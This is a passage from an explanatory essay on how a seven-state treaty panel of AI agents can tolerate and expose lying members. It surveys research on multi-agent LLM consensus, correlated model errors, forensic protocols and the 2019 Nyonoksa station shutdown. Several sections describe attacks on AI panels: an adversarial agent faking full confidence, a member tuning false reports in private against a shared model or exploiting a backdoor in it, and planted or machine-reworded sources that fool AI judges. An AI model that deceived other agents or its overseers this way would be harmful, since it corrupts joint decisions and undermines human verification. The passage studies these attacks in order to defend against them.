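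One version of this method asks each agent how confident it is. The other estimates confidence from the model's internal activations, using a small classifier trained on right and wrong answers. The second version raised the share of agents with the right answer from one in seven to all seven, both on maths problems and on questions about whether a request is safe to answer. Asking the agents raised the share on the safety questions only from 26 to 30 per cent.

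These results do not contradict the one-third theorem, partly because the "malicious" agents were just weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside an honest GPT-4o-mini, and were not trying to deceive anyone. For each task, the researchers chose ten questions on which the weaker models tended to do worse. In the first maths experiment, 63 per cent of all the agents' initial answers were right. Even if the honest agent was always right, the six malicious ones must have been right 57 per cent of the time.

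The other reason is that an agent can check the answer to a maths problem for itself. The theorem concerns inputs that only their owners know, such as a vote or a private sensor reading, so members have to rely on what others tell them. Agents that can solve a maths problem do not need to trust anyone, and they will agree because they all find the same answer. But with a flag about G's fermenter, A's agent cannot work out from G's report whether the fermenter ran for two days or nine, however well it reasons.

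### Agents that score one another's answers

Weighting answers by the confidence that agents report gives a liar an obvious opening. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested the method of Zheng and colleagues against an agent that gave poor answers and always claimed to be completely confident. They compared it with their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, which ignores claimed confidence:

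1. Each agent answers the question, scores its own answer and sends the answer to its neighbours.
2. It scores every answer it receives, using its own model.
3. It considers the answers that score lower than its own and discards up to F of the worst, where F is the number of unreliable neighbours it must withstand.
4. It reconsiders its answer in light of the remaining ones, and the process repeats for six rounds.

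The network must also have enough links that it stays connected when every agent ignores any F of its neighbours. In most tests, four of the seven agents used a strong model, two used a weaker one and one was adversarial, with F set to 3. The table shows results for fully connected networks:

| Questions | Strong model | Adversarial agents | Strong agents' accuracy before discussion | After confidence weighting | After Self-Anchored Consensus |
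|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 maths problems | GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 81% | 50% | 78% |
| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5 | 1 | 83–85% | 17% | 82% |
| Competition maths (HMMT-25) | GPT-5.6-sol | 3 | 100% | 10% | 93% |

Lee and colleagues show that one false claim of confidence can ruin a panel, and that their filter prevents most of the damage. But strong agents did slightly worse after filtered discussion than alone. Weaker agents often improved, so the discussion mainly benefited agents that could not solve the problem themselves. The method also assumes that agents can recognise a good answer, but an overconfident agent may discard the right one. The tests covered only one kind of adversary and only questions with known answers.

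*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a system in which "worker" agents write answers and a separate group of "evaluator" agents scores each one on five criteria, such as factual and logical consistency. The system combines the scores with a geometric median, the point whose total distance from all the evaluators' scores is smallest. This limits the influence of colluding evaluators as long as most evaluators are honest. It doesn't help when honest evaluators share a mistake, because the median will then reflect that mistake.

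### Who has the last word

The agents can have unequal roles. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of organising a team of two to five agents. In a linear team, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat team, all the agents talk to one another. In a hierarchical team, a higher-level agent reviews the others' work. The researchers made one agent faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle errors or by inserting errors into its messages.

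Average performance fell by 23.7 per cent in linear teams, 10.5 per cent in flat teams and 5.5 per cent in hierarchical ones. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical teams to the higher-level agent, which sees several versions of an answer and can notice when one is wrong. The drop also varied by task, from 22.6 per cent in writing code, where a small error can break the whole program, to 4.7 per cent in translation. Letting agents challenge the messages they received and adding an inspector to correct those messages recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the lost performance in the more vulnerable teams.

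The faulty agent never gave the final answer. A hierarchy of seven states' agents would be much less resilient if G supplied the top agent, and the states would probably disagree about who should supply it.

### How old the tested models are

| Experiment | Models | Released | Dishonest or faulty agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o | 2023–2024 | 1 in a team of 2 to 5 |
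| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 and 3.1 (8B) | 2023–2024 | Up to 6 of 7, all merely weaker models |
| Berdoz and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B | 2025 | 1 of 9 to 4 of 12 |
| Anand and Pappas | Llama-3.2-3B | 2024 | More than a third in some trials |
| Lee and colleagues | Several, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5.6-sol | 2023–2026 | 1 to 3 of 7 |

Most of these models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026. The two number games used only small models, so their success rates are weak evidence of how often a leading model would stall. Better models would probably follow instructions more reliably and solve more problems on their own. It is less clear that they would make more varied mistakes, which a panel needs if its members are to correct one another.

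### What a panel of ten judges is worth

Two judges are independent if learning that one has misjudged a case does not change the probability that the other has misjudged it too. The error correlation ρ measures how far they are from independence. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same cases.

Suppose each of n judges errs with probability e, and every pair has the same correlation. The share of judges who are wrong varies from case to case, and *SLMJury* (2026) gives the variance of that share as

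e(1 − e) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For m independent judges, the variance would be e(1 − e)/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the panel is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges with an error correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or 1.8 independent judges. Adding more hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/ρ:

| Error correlation | 7 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges | Upper limit |
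|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effective number measures how much errors average out across ordinary cases. Quorum formulas still use n because they count votes.

### Measured correlations between models

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8 per cent. Independent models with the same individual error rates would have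 reached about 94 per cent.

Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9.1 per cent of cases, whereas independent judges who all agreed would have been wrong in about 0.02 per cent. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and some of these cases were ambiguous. But even where at least 80 per cent of the people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

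Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors, which was 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges, apart from one unstable method that did better on one dataset and worse than a simple majority on another. Human judges' errors varied more, and Kohli estimates that ten of them would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. A panel of people and AI agents might therefore do better than AI agents alone, but Kohli did not test a mixed panel.

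Other studies found that models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with one third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote of 15 models was 84.3 per cent accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5 per cent.

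Newer models have the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All the models failed on the same 5.2 per cent of open-ended maths questions, so no vote among them could have answered those questions correctly. A calculation based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted that this would happen on only 2.3 per cent of questions.

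In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four checking tasks, such as finding errors in code. They estimated the "latent" correlation between the hidden tendencies behind yes-or-no votes. This is not the ρ in the formula for m. For repeated runs of a single model, the median latent correlation was 1.00, so taking the majority of three runs was practically useless. For open models from different families, it averaged about 0.6.

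They also calculated the error rate that remains however large a panel becomes. If each judge is right with probability p and the latent correlation is r, the limit is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √r)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.6, the limit is about 14 per cent. An unlimited number of judges would therefore reduce the error rate only from 20 per cent to 14.

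The states can still choose how many votes they require to uphold a flag. Li and Hai found that setting this threshold according to the cost of each kind of mistake and the correlation between errors reduced the total cost by 15.7 per cent compared with a simple majority. Most of the reduction came from weighing the costs.

### How one member can mislead every agent

Suppose each agent has a 10 per cent chance of accepting a false report from G. If their errors were independent, at least four of the seven would accept it about 0.3 per cent of the time. If all seven run on the same model and always err together, that figure rises to 10 per cent.

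Those figures are for an ordinary false report, but G can search for one that fools the panel. If G's agent runs on the same model as the others, G can test hundreds of versions on it in private and submit the most convincing. A backdoor in the shared model would help G even more, because one cue would trigger the same error in every agent. The average correlation between models therefore understates the risk from a member that can choose which report to submit.

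The agents of A to F would still follow the voting protocol correctly, so they would be classed as honest, and only G would seem to count towards f. But a misled agent can do as much damage as a lying one, so a cautious designer would count all seven as faulty, which no protocol for seven members can tolerate.

Agents on different models can also make the same errors if they read the same material. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that three agents sharing a source collection or a software tool may provide much less independent information than three separate messages suggest. If all seven agents use one search service, G only needs to influence what that service finds.

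### One planted source in many places

Open-source investigators, who work from public material, have long treated agreement between unrelated sources as a sign of truth. In the 2026 essay *Evidence Poisoning*, Dekens warns that such agreement is becoming easier to manufacture. The term means contaminating public information with false or misleading material that investigators later use as evidence. It may involve fabricated images, invented experts, or real footage with a false date.

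Suppose G wants to incriminate B. An anonymous account posts a fabricated screenshot of an order for B's laboratory, and other accounts repost it. A low-quality news site publishes an article about the posts, a second site translates the article but omits its caveats, and an AI search tool reports that "several sources" describe the order. Each of the seven agents may find a different page and conclude that it has confirmed what the others found. This resembles a Sybil attack, but G has multiplied the apparent sources for one false claim rather than its own votes.

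Dekens describes these patterns from an investigator's experience and illustrates them with hypothetical cases. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured the effect on four AI judges. They made up 80 false claims about invented people, so the judges could not already know the answers, and presented the claims as news reports from invented outlets. The table shows the share of false claims that each judge accepted:

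| Evidence shown | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical copies | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three differently worded reports, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

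The two small models treated copies as confirmation and largely ignored the notes. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim when told that the identical copies came from one source, but accepted every claim when the reports were worded differently and had no note. G could therefore make a lie more convincing by having a language model reword it a few times. The judges accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so they were responding to how claims were presented and had no way to tell which were true.

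### Counting origins instead of reports

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) sets out a practical test of independence, which is to trace each source's support for a claim back to its origin, called the "evidence root". Two articles based on one press release share a root, while two reporters who interview witnesses separately have different roots, even if they cover the same event. A summary of other reports adds no new root.

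A system can do part of this work automatically by grouping copies and showing each agent one report from each group. Metales and colleagues found that software that compares wording detected 92 per cent of lightly edited copies, but none of 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. They therefore also checked whether a later report named any people, places or organisations missing from the earlier one. This check detected most machine-made rewrites, but only 17 per cent of ordinary news reports derived from a shared source.

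They then inserted claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles. Without grouping, phi4 accepted between 57 and 67 per cent of the false claims. With both tests, it accepted 9 per cent when the attacker used copies, 14 per cent for rewrites and 34 per cent for rewrites with invented details. The defence also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2, the other judge in this test.

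One party can control several origins. If G pays three outlets to invent accounts with different details and no shared wording, each account appears to have its own root. Metales and colleagues describe this kind of collusion as an open problem. To detect it, the agents would need evidence from outside the articles, such as payment records or an inspector's visit to B's laboratory.

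## What counts as evidence that a member lied

Most of the defences so far limit the damage a false report can do without showing who is at fault. The median of seven fermenter readings stays accurate when F and G both report 2.0 days, but it would also stay accurate if their sensors had broken. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel) calls this masking faults, and argues for detecting them too. A group that only masks lies leaves the liars in place, and their number may grow until there are more than the defences can tolerate.

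Identifying a liar takes better evidence than ignoring one. If the members discard an honest reading, they lose one reading, but if they convict an honest state, they may be doing what the real liars want. The evidence also has to convince outsiders who do not trust the accuser. The table ranks the main kinds, starting with the strongest:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
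| Two signed messages that the rules forbid one member to send | The holder of the signing key broke the rules | Whether someone stole the key or the software failed |
| A signed record that fails an audit of the member's conduct | The member did not follow the protocol | Whether the software failed |
| A report that conflicts with trusted reference data | The report was false | Whether the member knew |
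| A report that conflicts with another member's | At least one of the two is false | Which one |
| A reading out of line with the others | The reading is unusual | Whether it is false |
| A missing report | It did not arrive | Why, and whose fault it was |

None of this evidence proves that a member meant to deceive. Someone with a stolen key can produce even the strongest evidence, so investigators still have to ask about intent.

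### Two signed messages that cannot both be honest

If G signs "two days" for A and "nine days" for B, the two messages prove the contradiction to outsiders as well, even years later. The proof holds even if every other member is dishonest.

The rules must specify which pairs of messages are forbidden, or G can claim that the second message corrected the first. *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017) describes precise rules of this kind for Casper, a voting procedure for the Ethereum blockchain. Participants called validators put down deposits and vote on checkpoints, which are regular snapshots of a shared record. Each signed vote links an earlier checkpoint to a later one. A validator must not sign two different votes whose later checkpoints have the same height (position in the sequence), or a vote whose span lies inside the span of another of its votes.

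A checkpoint becomes final when validators with two thirds of the deposits vote for a link to it, and two thirds then vote for a link from it to the next checkpoint. If two conflicting checkpoints both become final, at least one third of the validators, measured by deposit, must have broken a rule:

- If the two checkpoints have the same height, two groups of two thirds voted for them. These groups share at least one third (2/3 + 2/3 − 1), and everyone in the overlap broke the first rule.
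- If one is higher, the links leading to it must have jumped over the lower checkpoint and its successor, unless some of them broke the first rule. The voters who made the jump and those who made the lower checkpoint final again overlap by at least one third, and they broke the second rule.

Offending votes identify the validators who cast them. According to *Incentives in Ethereum's Hybrid Casper Protocol* (2019), any validator can submit a pair of these votes, and the signatures are sufficient evidence without any other records.

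Some contradictions are harder to spot because they span two rounds. Suppose the seven states use a protocol built to withstand two liars, with a quorum of five, but E, F and G are all dishonest. In round one, A, B, E, F and G sign a commitment to dismiss a flag, and A dismisses it. C and D have not yet received those messages. In round two, C, D, E, F and G sign statements that they have made no such commitment, and C and D then join a vote to uphold the flag. Nobody has voted twice in one round, but E, F and G have signed both the commitment and a denial that they made it, which no honest member could have done.

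*BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows when such proof is available in PBFT, a classic protocol in which 3t + 1 members tolerate t liars. If more than t members lie and cause contradictory decisions, one honest member's records from the signed version of PBFT are enough to prove that at least t + 1 of them lied, provided that no more than 2t are dishonest. In a group of seven states, t is 2, so if three or four lied and caused contradictory decisions, at least three of them could be proved dishonest.

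Small differences in a protocol's design can affect whether the group can prove who lied. One version of PBFT replaces some signatures with codes made from a key that the sender and receiver share. These codes convince the receiver but nobody else, since the receiver could have made them, and Sheng and colleagues prove that this version provides no evidence against anyone. They also compared three versions of another protocol, HotStuff, that are equally safe against t liars. The group can identify t + 1 liars if each vote states which earlier round it relied on, but at most one if votes omit that information, even with every honest member's records.

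Tolerating more liars can also make them harder to identify. With a reliable clock and signatures, seven members can tolerate three liars instead of two. But Sheng and colleagues prove that if such a protocol fails, the members can never prove the guilt of more than one liar. This may be because two groups of four among seven members can overlap in only one member.

### Logs that other members can replay

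Two contradictory messages prove nothing if A and B never compare them. PeerReview, a system that Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, built and tested, makes the comparison routine:

1. Each member logs every message it sends or receives. Each entry comes with a hash, a short code computed from the entry and the previous hash, so altering an old entry changes every later hash.
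2. With each message, the member signs and sends its latest hash, which commits it to everything in the log so far.
3. The recipients pass these signed hashes to other members who act as the sender's witnesses. The witnesses demand the log and check that it matches all the hashes. If G keeps one log for A and another for B, it cannot produce a single log that matches both.
4. The witnesses run the official program on the inputs in G's log. If the outputs differ from those G recorded, G did not follow the protocol.

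A mismatch "exposes" G, with evidence that any member can check. Honest members can never expose another honest member. Each member needs at least one honest witness. If up to two of the seven states may lie, two witnesses per member are enough, because if G is lying, at most one of its witnesses can also be a liar. In a group of 100 with up to 20 liars, guaranteeing that every liar has an honest witness takes 20 witnesses per member. By PeerReview's formula, six are enough if the group accepts a 1 per cent chance that some member has only dishonest witnesses.

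Replaying a log works only if the program always gives the same output for the same input, and AI models do not always do this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) outlines ways to control this variation.

PeerReview can enforce only written rules. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a shared storage system in which members may offer any amount of space, including none. Nobody can expose a freeloader who offers none, because the rules allow it. Similarly, if a treaty accepts "no data available" as an answer, G can give that answer every year without breaking a rule.

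PeerReview also cannot check whether the inputs a member logs are true. Haeberlen and colleagues mention a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. If G falsely logs "two days" as its sensor's reading, the replay will process that number without detecting that it is false.

### When silence can become proof

In PeerReview, a member that fails to answer is only "suspected", and the suspicion ends once it answers. A slow network could explain the missing answer, and even on a reliable network, outsiders may not know whom to blame. Suppose A complains that G never sent its data. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Vigil*, point out that the other members can't tell whether G failed to send it or A is pretending not to have received it. They prove that a single dishonest member can ignore up to f honest ones, where f is the number of liars the group is built to tolerate,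 without the others being able to tell who is at fault. In a group of seven built to tolerate two liars, G could therefore withhold its data from A and B indefinitely.

The required number of accusers must also allow for lost messages. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, with 2 per cent of messages lost, requiring only f + 1 accusers led to false accusations against 91.2 per cent of honest members, compared with 0.002 per cent when a majority was required.

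Members can sometimes prove whose silence stalled the group. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2025), in *Accountable Liveness*, show that this is possible exactly when fewer than half the members are dishonest and the network is unreliable less than half the time. In each period without progress, members sign statements blaming those who failed to do their part. Honest members never blame one another while the network is working, so a majority never blames an honest member during that time. The group discards periods whose pattern of blame does not fit the others, and can then conclude that any member whom a majority blamed in most of the remaining periods is dishonest.

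If the network is always reliable, this identifies close to one third of the members. If the network fails a third of the time and nearly half the members are dishonest, the figure falls to about one sixth. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the Tendermint agreement protocol, notes that the result counts members, not voting power, so groups that weight votes by reputation cannot apply the limits directly.

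### Why most flagged members may be innocent

A member that lies consistently does not send contradictory messages or go silent. The other members can still look for readings that do not fit, but such readings are only statistical evidence of a lie.

Suppose one of 100 members is lying. A test compares each member's readings with the others'. It has a 95 per cent chance of flagging the liar and a 5 per cent chance of flagging any honest member. On average it flags 0.95 liars and 99 × 0.05 = 4.95 honest members, so the chance that a flagged member is guilty is 0.95/5.90, or about 16 per cent. The result depends heavily on the size of the group and the rate of false alarms:

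| Group and test | Chance that a flagged member is guilty |
|---|---|
| 100 members, one liar, 5% false alarms | 16% |
| 100 members, one liar, 1% false alarms | 49% |
| 100 members, one liar, 0.05% false alarms | 95% |
| 100 members, one liar, flagged by two independent tests with 5% false alarms | 78% |
| 7 members, one liar, 5% false alarms | 76% |

A second test helps only if its errors are unrelated to the first one's. If a poor sensor caused the first false alarm, it will probably cause another.

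These figures also assume that somebody is lying. If all seven states are honest and the members test each one weekly, they can expect about 18 false alarms a year. A flag is therefore a reason to look for better evidence.

### Five silent stations after the Nyonoksa explosion

In August 2019, members of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) had to judge suspicious behaviour without proof. On 8 August, an explosion at a missile test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. The CTBTO has more than 300 monitoring stations worldwide, about 80 of which test the air for radioactive particles. Seven of these were in Russia. The host country operates the stations on its territory, and Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear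 blast* (2019) reports that Russia's Defence Ministry both ran the Russian stations and conducted the missile test.

Five of the seven stopped sending data. The dates below come from Reuters, which also reported when a CTBTO simulation showed the radioactive plume arriving:

| Station | Stopped transmitting | Simulated arrival of the plume |
|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | 10 August |
| Kirov | 10 August | 11 August |
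| Zalesovo | 13 August | 13 August |
| Bilibino | 13 August | Outside the mapped area |
| Peleduy | No exact date reported | No date reported |

Webb (2019), in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*, says only two stations were transmitting by 13 August, so Peleduy had probably stopped by then. Peleduy and Bilibino were back by 20 August. Three days later, Bushuev and Lasica (2019), in *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*, still listed the other three as offline. Meduza counted only four silent stations and reported that the one in the Altai region, where Zalesovo is, had resumed. The two stations that kept working, in Ussuriysk and Kamchatka, were not near the plume.

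Russian officials first told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". On 20 August, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that sending the data was "strictly voluntary for any country" and that the CTBTO's mandate did not cover weapons development. Russia thus first reported a fault and then claimed a right to withhold data.

The claim that transmission was voluntary had some legal basis, because the test-ban treaty had not entered into force. However, the CTBTO says that a facility agreement with Russia has been in force since December 2006. If transmission was voluntary, Russia broke no rule by stopping it, though the stoppage could still be evidence that Russia was hiding something. Russia may have had a motive to do so, because the mix of radioactive isotopes in the air could have revealed what kind of device exploded.

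### Could it have been a coincidence?

Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a scientist at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, calculated the odds that five stations would independently go quiet within days of one another. *Guest Post* (Pollack, 2019) reports the conclusion that this was "extraordinarily unlikely," and that it was even less likely that they would do so just after a nearby radiological accident.

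Suppose, for illustration, that each of seven stations has a 2 per cent chance of failing in any given week. There are 21 ways to choose five stations out of seven, so if failures are independent, the chance that at least five fail in the same week is about 21 × 0.02⁵, or one in 15 million.

But multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, and these stations had the same operator and may have shared network equipment. If a single fault had even a one in 1,000 chance of silencing five stations in a given week, a shared failure would be about 15,000 times as likely as five separate ones. Russia blamed a network problem, which could have been a fault of this kind. The calculation makes five separate breakdowns implausible, but it cannot distinguish a shared fault from an order to stop transmitting.

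Other details suggest that the stations stopped because of an order. They stopped on at least two different dates, which a single fault would not easily explain. Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo stopped at about the time the plume would have reached them, while the two stations far from its path kept working. Bilibino fits less well because it also stopped, even though it was outside the mapped plume.

When the Peleduy and Bilibino sensors came back online, they began sending the missing data, according to Reuters' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019). They had apparently kept recording, which fits either a network fault or an order to stop transmitting. A deliberate shutdown seems likelier, but the evidence for it is much weaker than two contradictory signed messages would be.

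The seven stations counted as a single source for corroborating a reading, because one ministry could stop them all from reporting. That ministry is still involved through its Special Monitoring Service, which helped to organise the CTBTO's *Technical Training for Russian-Speaking Station Operators of Radionuclide Monitoring Stations*, held in Dubna in April 2026.

Independent evidence had to come from other sources. Russia's own weather service later listed four isotopes found in Severodvinsk, which Pollack says confirmed that nuclear fission was involved. Rofer (2020) writes that monitoring stations some distance away gave the rest of the world early warning. European researchers have run an independent network, the "Ring of Five", since the Soviet Union's deception over Chernobyl, according to BloombergQuint's *Russia’s Last Nuclear Mishap Shows Cover-Ups Are Becoming Harder*. But such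 networks depend on the weather. In August 2019, a station in northern Norway detected raised radiation but could not gather precise data because the wind was blowing the other way.

### Sensors the host cannot alter

A sensor on G's territory can provide independent evidence if G cannot tamper with it. Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, separates two requirements. The equipment must report accurately, and the data must come from that equipment, date from the right period and be unaltered. Seals and inspections help with the first requirement, and digital signatures help with the second. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron explain that the host also needs assurance that the equipment will not reveal secrets unrelated to the treaty.

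Sandia National Laboratories worked for years on how to authenticate treaty monitoring data. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* considers a host and a monitor who each assume the other is deceitful, and examines forgery, alteration and the retransmission of old data. For instance, a member might replay a recording from a quiet week, so each signed reading should include the time or a serial number. Another Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommends public-key signatures for treaties with many parties. If members shared a secret key instead, any member able to check a reading could also forge one.

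A signature proves who sent a reading, but not that the reading shows what really happened. Suppose a sealed meter records the electricity that G's laboratory uses. If G powers the fermenter through a second cable, the meter will work as designed and sign a reading of zero. Similarly, a sealed camera will sign a picture of a photograph that someone holds in front of it. Inspectors therefore have to check how a sensor is installed and what surrounds it. Signed data also wouldn't have solved the problem in 2019, because signatures could have stopped Russia from sending false readings but not from withholding data altogether.

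Sealing every instrument would be expensive, so it matters how much sealing only a few would help. Grimes, Otto and Wilson of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory studied this in *Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Safeguards-Relevant Activities and Spoofing* (2022), using data from an example nuclear facility. They developed an algorithm that looks for revealing patterns in the facility's operating data, then used machine learning to assess how hard it would be for an operator to hide those patterns with false readings if some of the instruments were authenticated.

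An operator that invents readings must make them fit the ones it cannot change. If a sealed meter shows heavy electricity use, the operator cannot simply report an idle building. It needs an innocent explanation for the electricity, and every other reading has to fit that explanation. Each additional sealed instrument rules out more false explanations.

The connection between a sensor and the AI model also needs protection. In *Exploiting Internet of Things (IoT) Data Streams*, Plachinda and Reyes (2022) warn that someone who intercepts and alters the data in transit could keep an AI model from detecting the diversion of nuclear material. They propose a test bed for studying such attacks.

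### Checking from orbit

A satellite can observe a site without the host's equipment, although the host can still decide what to leave in view. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes relying on satellites to check limits on American and Russian nuclear weapons after the New START treaty, which was due to expire in February 2026. The two countries would exchange data and then make their weapons easier to see, for example by opening missile silos when a satellite passes or marking mobile launchers with codes.

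They also suggest displaying the warheads on a missile so that satellites can count them. A satellite could not tell a real warhead from a decoy, but the count would set an upper limit on the number of real ones. Images showing more launchers than a state declared would contradict its report, but if the numbers matched, the state might still have others out of sight.

Satellites would be less useful for a treaty on pathogen research, because they cannot show whether a fermenter is running inside a building, though they might record construction or deliveries that conflict with a state's report. Baker and colleagues' plan for checking AI agreements uses satellite images only to supplement six other layers of verification, including monitoring devices, interviews and whistleblowers.

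An image is also only as independent as its source. If B's satellite took the only picture of G's site, C still has to choose between B's word and G's. Pictures from several operators, including commercial ones, would be harder to dismiss. The members should promise not to obstruct one another's satellites. In a database of 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, found ten promises not to obstruct national monitoring, all in treaties between two states.

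### Committed records and random audits

Some records are too sensitive or too numerous to share in full. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a way to check such records for AI data centres. Devices on the network cables record what the computers do. The other side immediately receives signed hashes of these records, but not the records themselves. It can later demand a random sample of the records, which the owner must submit to a secure facility that reveals only whether the agreed rules were followed. If the owner has since changed a record, it will no longer match its signed hash.

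The seven states could do the same with laboratory logs. Suppose G files several hundred reports a year, 20 of them false, and inspectors check a random 10 per cent. If a check always reveals a lie, each false report has a 90 per cent chance of escaping, and all 20 escape with a probability of about 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent. The inspectors therefore catch at least one lie with a probability of 88 per cent:

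| False reports | 5% of reports audited | 10% audited | 20% audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 67% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% | 99% |

Random audits therefore work well against frequent lying, but poorly against a member that lies once when it matters most. Cankaya cites Aumann and Lindell's model of a "covert adversary", which wants to cheat without getting caught. The risk of detection deters cheating when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If G would lose twice as much by getting caught as it would gain by cheating, an 88 per cent chance of detection would deter it, but a 10 per cent chance would not.

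The members must choose the sample only after G has committed to its records, and by a method that G cannot predict. Otherwise G would lie only in the reports it knew nobody would check. Random selection also has a political advantage, because nobody has to make an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states tend not to request special inspections of a suspected violator that has a powerful ally.

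An audit also needs independent evidence to compare the record with, such as a sealed sensor's readings or a sample from the fermenter. A matching hash shows only that G has not changed the record since committing to it, and the record may have been false when G wrote it. If inspectors audit 10 per cent of reports and recognise every false one they audit, they have an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one of 20 lies. If they recognise a false report only half the time, the chance falls to 64 per cent.

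G might refuse to hand over a record that inspectors select. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat such a refusal as a violation in itself, and that members could presume the refusing member is hiding a more serious one. This rule would have prevented the argument over whether Russia's transmissions were voluntary.

A mismatch found in an audit may have an innocent cause. Cankaya mentions a cosmic ray that changes one bit of data, and errors in the auditing software. If members treat every mismatch as cheating, false alarms will destroy the agreement, but if they accept "malfunction" as an excuse, the audits will deter nobody. Cankaya therefore recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which errors are common. Members should also agree in advance on a series of increasingly detailed investigations that ends with a finding of either technical error or malice.

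## Limiting or removing a member

Once the members have evidence against G, they can lower the weight of its reports, quarantine its data, suspend its vote or expel it. If they quarantine its data, they keep receiving and storing it, but do not train the model on it or use it for verdicts until someone other than G has checked it.

| Response | What G loses | What the group still gets from G | Evidence that might justify it |
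|---|---|---|---|
| Lower weight | Some influence | Data, access to sites and a vote | Repeated readings out of line with others |
| Quarantine | Influence over the model and its verdicts | Data to compare, access and a vote | A report that conflicts with trusted reference data |
| Suspended vote | Its say in decisions | Data and access | Proof that G broke a rule, or a refused inspection |
| Expulsion | Everything | Nothing | Proof, and no prospect of useful cooperation |

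The choice of restriction depends partly on how the member cheated, because suspending its vote does nothing about false sensor readings, and quarantining its data does not stop it from blocking a quorum.

### Removing the right member and the wrong one

Suppose two of the seven states, F and G, are lying and messages can arrive late. Liars must then make up less than one third of the states.

| Situation | Members | Liars | Most liars the group can tolerate |
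|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody removed | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| G expelled | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest E expelled by mistake | 6 | 2 | 1 |
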